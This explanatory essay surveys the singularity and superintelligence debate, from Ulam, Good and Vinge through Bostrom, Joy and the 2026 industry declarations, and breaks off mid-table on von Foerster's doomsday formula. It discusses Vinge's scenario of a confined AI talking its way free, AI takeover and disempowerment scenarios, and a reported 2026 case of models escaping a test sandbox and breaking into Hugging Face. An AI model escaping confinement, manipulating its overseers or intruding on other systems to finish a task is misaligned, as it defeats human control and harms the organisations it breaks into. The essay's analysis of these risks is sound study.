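# Superintelligence and the singularity: why one is said to need the other, and whether AI, nanotechnology or genetic engineering could produce it

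## What singularity and superintelligence mean, and which technologies are named

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast and too deep for humans to predict or control. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains. Many people who expect a singularity expect superintelligence to cause it, and they often name artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering as possible sources of either.

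Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as reasoning, learning or writing software. Some writers include it under "robotics", a term they also apply to programs that have no physical body.

Nanotechnology, in the loose sense, is any technology whose working parts measure less than 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Computer chips had parts that small by 2006. In the narrower sense, it means molecular manufacturing, which is building objects by positioning molecules or atoms with precise mechanical control. The proposed machine for doing this is called an assembler. People who connect nanotechnology with the singularity mostly mean assemblers, or robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream.

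Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA. Discussions of human intelligence usually pair it with genetic selection, in which parents choose among embryos without editing their DNA. Selection can only draw on variants the parents carry, while engineering could in principle add others.

### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry. The curve y = 1/x does this as x approaches zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, "our ability to predict the future would break down". The word was therefore associated with both a runaway curve and a failure of prediction before anyone applied it to technology.

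The first known use of "singularity" for human history is in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) remembered his friend, the Hungarian-born mathematician and computing pioneer, and mentioned a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. That sentence, the only record of the conversation, comes straight after a worry of von Neumann's that people might one day lose their curiosity about science. In it, Ulam did not mention machine minds, which of the two men used the word, or what they thought would drive the change.

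In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion".

The modern use of "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He first used the term on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 piece for Omni magazine as his first attempt in print. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage, in which Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning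 point that nobody could see past, which he likened to "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He complained that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge set out the idea in full at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described the singularity as a point where existing models must give way to a new reality. Vinge credited Good with seeing the runaway growth in intelligence but not its worst consequences. Good had assumed the machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it, whereas Vinge thought it would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's because he saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity.

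The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he defined the singularity as a period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, so that the twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000 and the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000. Adding up a curve that doubles every ten years gives roughly 14 and 15,000, so his figures are somewhat high, but the thousandfold ratio is right. Such an exponential curve has a finite value at every date, so Kurzweil's singularity is a period of very rapid change rather than a singularity in the mathematical sense.

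### Three ideas under one name

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, complained that muddled use of the term had produced "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is the school he associated with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, while people intuitively expect the future to bring about as much change as the past did. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

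The *event horizon* school is Vinge's. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a smarter mind would do takes a mind that smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it will move, you must play at its level. But a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still say with some confidence who will win, so we can know something about the results a mind will get even if we know nothing about its methods.

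Good and Yudkowsky belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's example is people with brain implants who use their improved minds to design the next implants, so the loop does not require AI. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction going critical, until the process reaches physical limits.

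Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other but the strong claims mostly do not. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because it predicts what such minds will bring about. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because it assumes progress will continue at its old pace after minds running at transistor speed have taken over the research.

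Vinge drew on all three meanings. He estimated when superhuman intelligence would arrive from the trend in computer hardware, expected those minds to create still better ones on a shorter time scale, and held that human models would fail from then on. He avoided the contradiction by using the hardware trend only to date the event, not to describe what comes after it. Others have been less careful, and a speaker who announces the singularity may mean any of the three. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and in the same remarks described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is much closer to accelerating change than to Vinge's claim that human models would fail.

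### What would count as superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) described a machine intellect with general ability, far better than the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book of the same name relaxed "every" to "virtually all". Both definitions require broad ability, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom also counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as intelligence, along with book learning.

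Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster. Bostrom's 2009 essay gives an artificial neuron a millionfold speed advantage over a biological one. A human-like mind running a million times faster would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds, and the outside world would seem almost frozen to it. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together do more, and people can improve it by adding members or organising them better. It does best on work that splits into parallel parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things other animals cannot.

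Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993 between *weak superhumanity*, a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, and *strong superhumanity*, a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, greatly sped up, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living", and evidently thought it would not. He added that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, although he considered the strong one a better guide to what would follow.

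The dog example is a good argument that speed does not generally substitute for quality, but it is weaker when applied to humans. Dogs do no research, so a fast dog never gets any closer to building a better mind. People already do research on minds and machines, and a human-level intellect with a million years to work might well figure out how to build something of higher quality. Bostrom's book accounts for this by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning that each suits different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could eventually produce the others.

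It is less clear how far the collective form scales. In the discussion under the guide, one participant cited counts from four lists of discoveries and reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The participant concluded that adding more scientists now achieves next to nothing. Another replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The exchange was informal and neither side had data that could decide between the explanations, but it bears on whether a large enough crowd of ordinary minds would amount to a superintelligence.

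### Similar lists, different claims

Vinge's 1993 essay names four ways to create superhuman minds: computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He grouped the networks and interfaces as *intelligence amplification*, which raises human intelligence instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He started with a low standard for amplification, writing that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

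Nanotechnology is not one of the four. Vinge (1993) mentions it once in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of the essay, in an aside about Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised assemblers. As an example of how bad things might get, Vinge suggests that governments with such technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

In The Futurist, Kurzweil described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, that together usher in the singularity. In his account, genetics would cure disease and extend life. Nanotechnology would rebuild bodies, brains and the material world. Its most radical use would be to put billions of tiny robots into the brain, where they would supplement its 100 trillion slow connections with fast ones and link it to machine intelligence. He considered robotics, by which he chiefly meant AI, the most powerful of the three,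 and wrote that nanotechnology is "powerful but not necessarily intelligent".

He was close to dismissive of genetics as a way to improve the mind. He put the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, and all human brains together at 10^26, and said that changes to the genome would not appreciably raise either number. This argument rules out less than it seems to, because counting operations measures only speed and scale. Two people whose brains perform about the same number of operations can differ a great deal in what they can work out, and anyone selecting or editing for intelligence would be after that kind of difference.

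*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for Wired, grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the initials GNR before Kurzweil's book appeared. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, traced his unease to a meeting with Kurzweil in 1998. He wrote about the dangers of these technologies, above all from things that copy themselves. He feared that genetic engineering could produce an artificial plague, and that nanotechnology could produce assemblers that multiply until they destroy the biosphere. Neither disaster requires a mind greater than a human one. Robotics is the exception, because Joy thought intelligent robots were feasible within decades and feared that they would replace humanity. Even so, citing him for the view that all three fields lead to superintelligence is a misreading.

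*SRG 4*, another guide from the same reading group, sets out the five paths in Bostrom's book and his view of each. One is AI, whose course he considered unclear and possibly abrupt. Another is *whole brain emulation*, which means running a working software copy of a scanned brain. The procedure Bostrom described in The Conversation is to preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, photograph them through microscopes, trace the connections with software, combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a very large computer. He thought this would take sophisticated equipment but no new theoretical breakthrough. The third path is biological cognition, in which genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Networks and organisations might also become superintelligent as systems, and the internet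 is one candidate.

The remaining path is brain-computer interfaces, which Bostrom included mainly to explain his doubts. Implants carry health risks, they would struggle to outperform eyes and hands, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Vinge was more optimistic about interfaces, but he counted screens, software and teamwork as well as implants, and he too was cautious about implants alone. He thought 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second, but only with a very large, precisely placed web of electrodes. Adding to the brain's existing pathways would be far harder still.

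Bostrom's 2009 essay presents molecular manufacturing as one of the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly, not as a way to create one.

| Author | AI | Nanotechnology | Genetics and biology | Other routes named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge | Route to superhuman minds | Not a route | Route, by improving the natural intellect | Networks; human-computer interfaces |
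| Kurzweil, in The Futurist | Most powerful of three revolutions | Rebuilds the world; expands minds through robots in the brain | Health and long life; little gain in brain capacity | None separate from the three |
| Joy | Danger: robots that replace humans | Danger: runaway assemblers | Danger: engineered plague | None |
| Bostrom, in *SRG 4*, and his 2009 essay | Path, possibly abrupt | Product of superintelligence | Path, by gradual progress | Brain emulation; networks and organisations; brain-computer interfaces (doubtful) |

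Vinge and Bostrom were both reassured that there are several ways to reach superintelligence, because the failure of one would then matter less. A participant in the reading group objected that there are not really many paths and that they are not independent. Vinge's notes partly support this objection. In 1993 he wrote that his first three routes depended largely on better computer hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with comments he added in 2003, extends this to the fourth route, because biology also depends on computers, though indirectly. A long stall in hardware progress would therefore slow all four routes.

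## The argument that superintelligence is what makes the singularity everyone's concern

The shortest statement of the argument is a parenthesis in Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge wrote that, for him, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". On this view, inventions could accumulate faster than anyone could make good use of them and human history would still continue, because people would be no more intelligent than before.

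Vinge took this alternative from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley who argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would soon end on its own. Two Caltech professors, Dickerson and Delbruck, explained his reasoning in separate reviews in 1970. Stent thought that progress depends on a "will to power", a desire to control the outside world that people acquire by growing up insecure. Progress makes life more secure, so each generation raises children with less of this desire. Eventually a few driven people keep the economy running while everyone else lives at leisure, much as Stent imagined life in Polynesia. He also expected scientific progress to end. Chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left, physics was becoming too expensive and its goals unclear, and mathematics had no end but might go beyond what the human brain evolved to handle.

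Dickerson did not believe it. When farming freed many people from the daily struggle for food about 11,000 years ago, most of them did not become idle, and the surplus supported craftsmen and later cities and writing. He also noted that Stent was inconsistent, declaring chemistry and biology finished because their subject matter is finite, and physics finished because its subject matter is infinite. Half a century later, biology still has deep problems to solve, so the forecast now looks wrong. Stent's reasoning still helps to explain Vinge's argument, because weakening motives and limited brains are both limits on people. Vinge pointed out that Stent had named transhuman intelligence as something that would break his projections.

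Vinge had his own version of the golden age, for a world in which machine minds prove impossible or need far more computing power than most researchers thought. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of hardware design, computers would stop improving in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would have some very powerful equipment and would probably consider it a golden age, but progress would be over. The best outcome Vinge could imagine was for humans to become their own successors and have a golden age in which progress continued. Twelve years later, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) presented the singularity as one of several scenarios, including one in which hardware and software settle into a lasting equilibrium.

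The contrast between a singularity and a golden age overlooks the possibility that technology might keep accelerating without any superior minds. If it produced more inventions than anyone could absorb, the result might be disruptive rather than comfortable.

Kurzweil drew a similar line for a different reason. In The Futurist, he wrote that nanotechnology is powerful but not necessarily intelligent, and that people can at least try to manage its powers, "but superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled". For managing nanotechnology, he had in mind a proposal from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for the technology. Under it, nanotechnologists would give up building anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment without human control or override. Kurzweil also wanted much more investment in defensive technologies, but he proposed nothing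 comparable for superintelligence. This alarmed him less than one might expect, because he thought people would merge with their machines and that machine intelligence, as a product of human civilisation, should still count as human. A reader who doubts the merger is left with his claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled.

### The argument step by step

Neither author wrote this out as a formal argument. Put together from Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, it goes roughly like this:

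1. Intelligence produces all other technology.
2. A greater intelligence would therefore speed up every field of technology, including the making of still greater intelligences.
3. People cannot predict what a mind better than their own will do.
4. Such a mind would not be a tool that its owners can direct, as other inventions are.
5. So its effects would reach everyone, and no group of people could stay outside them.

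The claim that intelligence produces technology is empirical, and history strongly supports it. Vinge argued that animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such experiments faster still to open a similar gap between themselves and humans. But history shows only that technology needs intelligence, not that intelligence is enough. Between 1700 and 1950, human brains stayed much the same, while population, knowledge, equipment and institutions changed.

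Whether a greater intelligence would speed up everything is also an empirical question, but it is harder to answer because nobody has yet observed one. The answer depends on how much of research is thinking rather than waiting for experiments, factories or money.

The claim that a superintelligence would be unpredictable is the most conceptual step in the argument, because it nearly follows from the meaning of "better". But as Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example showed, the claim applies to a mind's methods and not its results. A mind whose methods we cannot foresee might still reliably do what we asked, so unpredictability alone is not enough to support the argument.

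This argument depends heavily on the claim that a superintelligence would not be a tool, which is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Unlike a hammer, a mind of the sort Good described would presumably make plans. Whether people could still keep it within bounds is an engineering question. Drexler thought they could, by confining the machine or building rules into it and then examining its results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, able to exchange only limited data with captors who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would build the unrestricted version.

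There is now a little evidence on confinement. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for models and data that would help them complete the test. This happened without a million-to-one speed advantage, so confinement can fail well before the point at which Vinge argues it must. But OpenAI worked out what had happened and published an account of it, which is much more control than the captors in Vinge's argument had.

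A mind that people cannot predict or direct might in principle stay in one laboratory, so the argument needs a reason to expect that it would not. Vinge's reason was competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that if one government forbids it, someone else will just get it first. This is an empirical claim about governments and companies, and he offered no cases to support it. If the superior minds are amplified people, everyone would still feel the effects, but some people would be causing them. Vinge worried that intelligence amplification for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

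### Two claims that people run together

The claim that a singularity requires superintelligence is easily confused with the claim that a danger to all humanity requires it. Vinge asserted only the first, and his words "for me" make it partly a choice of definition. If "singularity" means the arrival of superhuman minds, the claim is true by definition. If it means technological change too fast and deep for humans to predict or control, the claim could be false, for instance if runaway economic growth brought about such change without any new kind of mind.

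As for danger, a story Joy retells from 1945 is enough to refute the general claim. Before the first atomic test, the Manhattan Project physicists worried about Edward Teller's calculation that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Teller later said he had been able to rule it out entirely. Without any superhuman intelligence involved, the physicists went ahead with a test that, as far as they knew, carried a small risk to everyone alive.

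So a danger to all humanity does not require superintelligence. This leaves open whether the other dangers are easier to handle, as Kurzweil thought, and whether any of them would also count as a singularity.

### Things that copy themselves

Joy's essay makes the fullest case that technology could endanger everyone even without superintelligence. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots differ from earlier weapons because they can replicate: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". He also thought they would be much easier to obtain. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

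His most famous example is "grey goo", which he took from Drexler. Drexler described artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than a solar cell, that could crowd out real plants. He also described tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The name reflects the idea that such things need not be impressive, and would be superior only in the way that a weed is.

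The estimate of "days" assumes repeated doubling. A replicator with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would need roughly 100 doublings to match the dry mass of all life on Earth. At one doubling an hour, that takes a little over four days, provided that nothing slows it down, such as a shortage of energy or raw material. The speed comes from exponential growth, so this scenario doesn't need the planning that drives stories about superintelligence.

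One reply is that this would be a catastrophe and not a singularity, because replicators that ate the biosphere would end technological change rather than speed it up. That seems right, so grey goo does not undermine Vinge's claim.

Kurzweil replied that people can manage the danger, but the Foresight guideline is a weak answer to Joy, because an agreement among nanotechnologists does nothing to stop a terrorist who never signed it. Kurzweil seems to have recognised this, since he and Joy together criticised the publication of the 1918 flu genome on the web as a dangerous blueprint. The underlying contrast with superintelligence is easier to defend. A replicator can only vary blindly and does not study the defences against it to find a way round them, so defenders can work on a problem that mostly stays the same. Still, as Drexler remarked, people have enough trouble controlling viruses and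 fruit flies, so the difference may be one of degree.

It also matters whether anyone can build an assembler, which is a question for engineering evidence. Joy's reasons for believing it possible were poor. Physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he changed his mind in 1999 when a colleague told him that nanoscale molecular electronics had become practical. But making circuits from single molecules doesn't show that anyone can build a machine that copies itself. His fear of an engineered plague is better founded because viruses already replicate.

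### Losing control without noticing

Joy's essay also quotes a long passage describing a very different scenario, which he had found in a book by Kurzweil. He discovered only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Kaczynski suggested that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the system became too complex for humans to run. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide", even though the machines had not seized power and people had not knowingly handed it over.

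Kaczynski began by supposing that machines can do everything better than people can, so his scenario involves superintelligence, although it is sometimes offered as a case of losing control without it. His machines are as clever as Vinge's, but control passes to them in a different way.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the idea without assuming a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI system that plots against people. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that dependence disappears, and with it much of the reason to look after human interests. The effects also reinforce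 each other, because those who gain economic power from AI can use that power to influence laws in ways that speed up the replacement of people.

AI does have to outcompete people at most of the things they do for society, which is demanding but requires less than superintelligence. A system that does the accounts slightly worse than an accountant, at a hundredth of the price, will probably get the work. So this looks like a danger to all humanity that doesn't require a mind far better than the best human ones. It is a less convincing example of a singularity. The change would be very deep, and people would have lost control of it, but it could take decades, and its general direction would be predictable, since Kulveit and colleagues already predict it.

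Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out how people might respond. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the decline, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may decline to walk through.

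He is surely right to expect resistance, and AI's path will be less smooth than the scenario suggests. But the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe also weakens resistance. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI removes that need, opposition has to come early to have much effect, when the harm is still small and easy to dispute.

Jedlička also offers a possible counterexample to Vinge. By a "social singularity" he means a break in the life of a society that comes from people expecting a technological singularity, whether or not one arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. In the same way, people who expect superintelligence might organise, panic or fight over it long before anyone builds it. This would be a discontinuity without superintelligence, though the runaway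 change would be social rather than technological. It would also depend on people believing that superior minds were coming, since expecting only better phones and cheaper solar panels would presumably not cause such a reaction.

### A very large number of ordinary minds

A harder case for Vinge is a large population of AI systems, each about as capable as a human. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, began a lecture in October 2026 by listing as his credentials that he was a human being, that there was one of him, and that he had taken almost 40 years to gain the experience to give it. None of this would be true of a program of equal ability. People can pass on what they know only through language, which is slow, as Kurzweil observed in The Futurist, while machines can exchange the learned patterns themselves. A company that trained one competent artificial researcher could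 therefore run a million of them, limited mainly by computing power.

Suppose someone did this and technology raced ahead as a result, though no member of the group was cleverer than a good human scientist. Would superintelligence have caused the singularity?

Whether this group counts as superintelligent depends on the definition. Vinge's list of routes included networks that become superhuman entities together with their users, so he was willing to count a group, although this one would lack the strong superhumanity he considered most important. Bostrom's collective superintelligence is a system of smaller intellects that, as a whole, far outperforms any cognitive system that exists today, presumably including human science.

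If a group is judged by its performance, Vinge's claim can never fail, because any crowd that set off runaway change would count as superintelligent for having done so. To make the claim testable, one has to fix the standard in advance, either by the ability of individual members or by what the group can do on an agreed set of tasks. By the first standard, a crowd of human-level AIs that caused a singularity would prove Vinge wrong.

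The crowd could also speed up progress, but it would be less mysterious than a superior mind, because a person could follow the work of any one member, though not the work of all of them. Something like this has already happened in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI put online 722 papers written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that mathematicians expect to need months, perhaps years, to understand the proofs. A backlog like that comes from the number of proofs at least as much as from their depth.

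### The view that superintelligence is the wrong idea

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, questions the concept of superintelligence, which the cases so far take for granted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects and compare it to electricity, but they object to treating it as something like a separate species. In a passage quoted in a summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the essay calls "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and proposes replacing them with *capability* and *power*. Capability is what a system can do, and power is how much it can change in the world. A very capable system without money, machines or permission to act has little power, and people decide whether to grant those things.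 Kurzweil moves straight from capability to power when he states that superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, went further and described superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". One of their reasons was that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and AI is one of those tools, so AI systems should be compared with people who also have AI. They doubted that AI can outperform people at many real-world tasks by as much as it does at chess. For example, more computation cannot remove all the uncertainty about elections and other geopolitical events. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting such events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

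Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that life on the African savannah did not push humans towards the best possible forecasting scores, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that his argument relies on the biological notion of ability that they reject, and that they never claimed a time-traveller from the savannah could predict elections.

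Their argument is the stronger one, but their standard has a problem. If people forecast better using AI than they did before, it attributes the improvement to human ability even when the AI does nearly all the work. A better test is whether the results get worse when the human leaves. In 1993, Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to see what human intuition could add to a strong program. People later organised such contests, and for some years the human partner helped. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human adds little or nothing.

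Their other reason is that AI affects society only after developers turn models into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt, and each of these steps can only go so fast. They note that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. They concluded that AI systems that improve their own design would not become superintelligent, because the main bottlenecks lie outside the systems. They also consider it fairly easy to keep AI under control even if its goals do not match human ones.

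An essay on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair point about the logic, but a more specific weakness is that the long chain describes adoption by customers. When an AI company uses its own systems to do AI research, it has no customers to persuade and few laws to change.

Narayanan has since given this possibility more weight. In 2025, he and Kapoor said they barely discussed recursive self-improvement because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". In a note on Anthropic's data from the same year, he insisted that handing tasks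 to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, which is itself a long way from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps them in control. But he added that "full" self-improvement, in a closed loop without people, could upset this balance, and suggested it as a target for regulation. Narayanan, the best-known critic of the intelligence explosion, still thinks nobody is close to one, but he now sees the danger in roughly the same place as Good did in 1965.

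The disagreement is therefore less about the direction of AI than it first appears. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at almost every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed, so someone could accept all three directions but reject the speed, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for the economy.

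### The declarations of 2026

In 2026, several leading figures in the technology industry announced that the singularity had begun or was close. Kahn collected their statements in the Fortune article. Clark made the most detailed case in an annual lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, which he published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026).

| Speaker | Occasion | What the statement describes | Does it presuppose superintelligence? |
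| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | January | "We have entered the singularity", with no definition | Unclear |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July, a podcast | A continuing exponential curve | No |
| Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | August, a letter to investors | A changed business world since 1 January | No |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October, the IMF lecture | AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep up | Only in a sentence he quotes from Vinge |
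| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A Stanford podcast | Humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" | Perhaps, as the summit still ahead |

Altman's case shows how easily people can confuse different senses of "singularity". ABC News defined it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. That is the intelligence explosion, but the definition is the reporter's, not Altman's. Altman called the singularity the moment that he and others "used to talk about at the lunch table", and predicted that it would be "hugely positive". Those remarks do not commit him to the existence of a superior mind.

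The Collison brothers, who run the payments company Stripe, conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was business data that Stripe shared with Kahn. Since January, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe's Atlas service had more than doubled, and new sign-ups to Stripe itself had risen by 50% in a year, the largest increase ever. The median new customer of 2026 was also earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 at the same stage. These figures are striking, but they cover only one company's customers. An analysis of census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute shows more modest growth across the United States, with one-person firms up 20% since 2025 and the formation of larger ones roughly flat. The institute credits AI tools that let one person do the work of several. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these figures, because they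 are what one would expect from a very useful general-purpose technology.

Clark made the bolder claim that "convincing evidence" of the singularity's start had arrived this year. He defined the singularity as AI systems drastically increasing the pace of science and technology, so that humans find it hard to keep up. His evidence included AI solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He cited Vinge as an authority, quoting his sentence about what happens "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress".

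Clark's evidence does not meet the standard in that sentence. He described early signs that AI can do frontier research, which is remarkable, but a system can work at that level alongside people without greatly exceeding them in virtually every domain. He also expected the general acceleration of science only "in the coming years". By his own definition, then, he announced the beginning of a speed-up and did not need superintelligence for it. Clark openly calls himself both a narrator of AI and an agent behind it.

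Two days after the lecture, the economist Quiggin (2026) took the opposite view in *The Singularity has been postponed*. He wrote that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He was reprinting his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he thought had anticipated nearly all of the current claims. His test for a singularity is the one Vinge proposed, the arrival of superhuman minds. Most people who say the singularity has begun are talking about speed, so Quiggin and the Collisons could both be right.

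## What long-run growth data show about runaway change

One way to check whether change can run away without superhuman minds is to look at the past, when every mind involved was human. The best-known attempt appeared in the journal Science on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a formula to them:

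N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity, which is why the paper is titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size. In exponential growth, that rate stays fixed and every doubling takes equally long. Under the doomsday formula, the population doubles each time about half the remaining time has passed. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

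The date was partly a joke, but the fit was serious. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect infinitely many people. In an interview with Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the estimate had a margin of five and a half years either way. In the table below, the real figures for 1960 and 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the 2026 figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

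| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
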